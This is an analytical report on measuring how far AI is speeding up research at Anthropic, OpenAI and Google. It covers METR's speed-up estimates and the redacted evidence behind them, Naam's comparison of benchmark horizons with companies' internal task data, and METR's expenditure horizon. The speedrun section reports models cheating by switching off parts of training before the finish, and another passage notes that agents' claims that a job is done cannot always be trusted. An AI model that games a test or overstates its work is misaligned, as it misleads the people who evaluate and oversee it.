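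In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. These positions are compatible because the threshold is meant to give early warning, before the danger arrives.

METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table lists it alongside Anthropic's figures, including those in two models' system cards. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks.

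| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's private version of that report | Just below 2, possibly above |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement for October | About 2 (1.3 to 3 is plausible) |

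METR used Anthropic's index of benchmark scores to compare recent progress with the pace before October 2025. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A developer's claim about its released models can therefore lag behind what its unreleased models can do.

The benchmark interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it doesn't establish whether Anthropic had reached a factor of two. How a company should respond to such a result depends on where its policy puts the burden of proof. Anthropic could carry on as before if the policy requires evidence that the threshold has been crossed, but it would need the stronger safeguards if the policy requires evidence that the threshold has not been crossed.

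Whether the threshold is met also depends on how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7, which is still below two on a strict reading of the threshold.

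### How solid METR's estimate is

Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, says METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave roughly a twofold speed-up. She considers the strongest objection to be from Toby Ord, who points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for this reduces the speed-up to about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the benchmark scores, which were the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted.

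Shlegeris's reply may be correct, but readers can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

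Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but it leaves public evidence that supports an estimate between Ord's 1.4 and METR's 2, and readers have to trust METR's judgement to move towards the upper figure.

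METR also acknowledged that the index may exaggerate the improvement in real research because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up an individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

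Some widely quoted conclusions are individuals' readings of the study rather than METR's findings. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold. In its published review, METR called this only plausible for the July models. Readers outside METR drew broader conclusions. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speed-up this year, called the study a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris put the chance of AI companies building superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Such forecasts also depend on assumptions about whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but was not confident because its view had changed several times during the study.

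Anthropic then gave two answers, as Zinner describes. On 9 November, it concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it announced in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

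The filing in effect builds in a margin, since Anthropic did not wait for a released model to show a clear doubling. Later in November, it postponed the initial training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to HuffPost Greece's report *Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no safety incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. The company planned to use the time to improve its alignment standards and the protection of its model weights, and Amodei said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

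## From test tasks to real work

A limit found on test tasks matters to employers, or to anyone forecasting the pace of AI research, only if it also holds in real use. METR faced this problem at Anthropic, where gains on easily checked tasks may have made the gains in research look larger than they were. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how well agents do work assigned by the companies' own staff, which can be compared with benchmark results.

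### How work differs from a test

| | In a typical test | An example from work |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The instructions contain what the agent needs | A script looks unused, but another team's weekly report depends on it |
| Goal | The criteria are fixed | A manager asks why a program is slow, then decides she wants it replaced |
| Other people | The agent works alone | Two teams are changing the same code |
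| Mistakes | A failed run costs only the run | A wrong setting wastes a week on a computing cluster |
| Feedback | The result arrives within hours | Nobody knows whether a training method helps until a large model is finished |
| Checking | A program grades the result | Reviewers disagree about whether an analysis supports its conclusion |

Lee makes several of these points about benchmarks in general, and adds that it is sometimes unclear at work which task needs doing. Witkin quotes METR's list of differences, in which METR expects tasks to be harder when they involve coordinating or competing with other agents. Slow feedback is hard to build into a test. The tasks behind METR's original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to the *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they could hardly include work whose results take weeks to appear.

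Checking can be difficult even in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, with formal versions of many proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) recounts that the next day OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

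Real work differs from test tasks in some ways that help the agent. The agent can ask questions, and the user can correct it partway through. Missing context also matters less if the agent can look things up. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research software, and one team that used to hold office hours for such problems has stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns the kind of local knowledge that a newcomer lacks.

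### What the companies measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers January to July. Its tasks are requests that people in the research organisation made to coding agents, so no evaluator selected them. It counts staff who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. OpenAI sorted the requests by how long it estimated a person would need and used an AI agent to classify the outcomes. OpenAI left out requests with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

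Success rates generally rose at every level of difficulty, but over the previous six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The interventions don't contradict this claim, because OpenAI's definition has the intern working under human direction.

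An update on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration*, reports how often agents finished tasks without help. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rate varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

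| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

If the monitoring requests were mostly short, length explains part of the spread. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looks finished can need a lot of correction, so users can't always trust an agent's claim that a job is done.

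Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Google DeepMind published a very similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The Rundown AI explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. It adds that the index behind the estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The difference between this 26% and OpenAI's 46% is meaningless because Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, including work nobody gave to an agent, while OpenAI's is a success rate on delegated tasks.

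### Naam's comparison

Naam used the companies' data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He then used the conversion from Epoch AI's capability index, described earlier, to estimate the lengths that METR's tasks would have predicted. Those were roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long as the figures from the companies' data.

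He accepts that the benchmark charts may be correct about the benchmarks, but he objects to reading them as descriptions of what AI can do in a company. He also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% figure at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than one would expect from extending METR's trend or from *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario.

The comparison combines two measurements made in different ways, and several of the differences affect the size of the gap.

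One possible explanation for the gaps is whose working time is measured. METR times skilled contractors who are new to the project, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. A bug that takes a contractor five hours might take the person who wrote the code half an hour. If the companies' estimates reflect their own experts, dividing the gaps by ten leaves a factor of about four at Google and three at OpenAI. Since ten is the top of the range, expert speed probably can't explain the whole gap at 80% success. It explains even less if the companies' estimates are closer to an ordinary programmer's pace.

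OpenAI also estimated its task times instead of measuring them, and errors in the estimates lower the success rate on tasks that appear short. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of short tasks and 40% of long ones. If three in ten of the tasks labelled short are really long, its observed success rate on that group is about 79%, so it misses the 80% mark even though it does short tasks very reliably.

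Impossible requests, such as one for data that doesn't exist, lower the success rate just as broken test tasks do. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, an agent can't reach an 80% success rate at any task length. Naam adjusted for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agent's tools, so his figure of 16 minutes is higher than the one OpenAI's data give directly. He reports that the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

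Users also choose what to delegate, which affects the trend in success rates more than their level. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and never improve. If routine tasks make up 26% of requests in March and 72% in October, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, the same as OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges changes in delegation may explain part of its improvement.

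The evidence on how the requests changed is mixed. In September, OpenAI reported that staff were delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which should lower the success rate. But it also found notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, which have the highest success rates in the November table. Those findings measure how much text agents produced for each kind of work, not how many tasks they received, so they can't be used to correct the trend. A shift as large as the one in the example seems unlikely, but nobody outside OpenAI can rule out a smaller one.

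Finally, METR and OpenAI treat human help differently. METR's agents work alone, with instructions that are supposed to be complete. OpenAI's agents often get an incomplete request, and the November figures credit them only when they finish without intervention. An agent that sensibly stops to ask which of two datasets the user meant may therefore lose credit. If unaided successes were still fewer than half of all successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, the 35% success rate without help would correspond to over 70% when successes with help are included. This is only an illustration, because the two posts use different methods and periods, but it shows how much the success rate depends on whether a person is available to help.

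### Why the choice of 80% matters

OpenAI's two time bands allow a rough check on Naam's claim about growth. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the two success rates at the bands' geometric midpoints (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

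The same data therefore support fast growth at one success rate and almost none at the other. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie far below both bands, so those figures depend heavily on the curve's assumed shape. (The 16-minute figure matches Naam's, but he made an adjustment that this calculation leaves out.) Still, the pattern makes sense if stronger agents are finishing more long tasks while vague requests and broken tools continue to cause failures on some short ones.

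The gap in level is also smaller at 50%. METR measured a horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's June model, counting cheating as failure. That is about five times the 2 hours 15 minutes implied by OpenAI's October data, and expert speed alone could explain the difference. The real gap may well be larger, because staff had stronger models by October and METR doesn't consider Sol's figure robust.

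Naam himself sets out the forecasters' answer to the gap in level. METR knew that experts would be faster than its contractors, and *AI 2027* warned that benchmark times and real times could differ greatly. If horizons keep doubling, a constant gap only delays the forecasts. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months, and a factor of three is a delay of less than seven months. Naam replies that the gap isn't constant, but his evidence is weakest here because it relies on the 80% figure over a few months when the mix of requests was changing.

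OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original, more easily checked tasks. People disagree about how to interpret the difference, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Naam has good reason to warn companies not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can hand over. But his data don't show that progress on real work is slow in general, since success on the longer tasks rose quickly over the same months.

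### Tasks that call for judgment

Most of OpenAI's requests have an outcome that a classifier can look for, but choosing a research direction or judging an argument's quality does not. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. That comparison is more informative than a low score alone, because the people applied the same vague standard. It is less clear how closely skill at judging philosophy is related to skill at judging experiments.

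According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The article also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar was lower than usefulness (for example, a design good enough to be worth discussing) or the statements cover different groups of designs. Either way, the models improved over the year, and the best of them were still close to the bar.

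Finding no useful designs is stronger evidence when more designs are tested. Zero useful designs among ten would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, and zero among fifty with a rate of up to 6%. Human scoring also adds noise, as it did when maintainers reviewed software patches. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the weaknesses of AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

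OpenAI's interviews with its own researchers gave similar results. The researchers complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", and credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said the company's coding agent Codex had contributed key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety still credited people with all the main ideas. One interviewee had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. Credit for an idea that came up in conversation is hard to divide, and the researchers have a stake in how it is divided, so these accounts are better evidence of a change in how researchers work than of how much the agents contributed.

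### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon leaves out cost. An agent may solve a problem that takes a person a day, but use computing that costs more than the person's salary for that day. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy on smaller budgets, and the person is on larger ones. The budget is measured in dollars and includes labour, the cost of running the AI and the computing used for experiments.

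METR estimated how much work goes into improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, much of it spent on ideas that failed. At an assumed $150 an hour, each 1% costs roughly $2,500.

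If *A*(*B*) is the percentage speedup an agent achieves with a budget of *B* dollars, the expenditure horizon is the budget at which

*A*(*B*) = *B* / 2,500

Here is an invented example:

| Budget | Agent's speedup | Human speedup for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 1.3% | 4.0% |

This agent has an expenditure horizon of $3,000. It finds a few improvements cheaply and then gets stuck, while people keep making progress at a steady cost. If people needed only $1,250 per 1% improvement, the horizon would drop to about $1,300, so the result is sensitive to the estimate of human cost.

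METR calls that estimate very uncertain, and it may not fit METR's other figures. METR puts the total human effort at about $250,000, which would buy only 100 speedups of 1% at $2,500 each. The contest's overall 33-fold speedup is equivalent to about 350 of them. Either early improvements were much cheaper than later ones, or one of the estimates is wrong.

In the July 2026 results, six models started from the 78th record, set in March, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved one of about 1.5%.

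The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though he considered most of them adjustments to existing settings. He singled out one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 for praise. Models also cheated several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

This is a hard test because it starts from a late record, after 77 earlier steps had used up the easier improvements. An agent might have a much larger expenditure horizon on a fresh problem. The models are also older than the ones OpenAI's researchers were using by October. The Decoder notes that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends.

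METR tested agents working alone, whereas most researchers work with them. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, so two days of ordinary use cost more than the largest expenditure horizon METR found. Staff evidently value the help. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In another poll, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024.

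Those answers are about hypothetical trades. In theory, a person who knows when to use an agent should do better than the person or the agent alone, but METR found in earlier work that people with AI help sometimes did worse than people without it. To measure the benefit properly, a company would need to have the same researchers do comparable work with and without agents. METR thinks this experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise.
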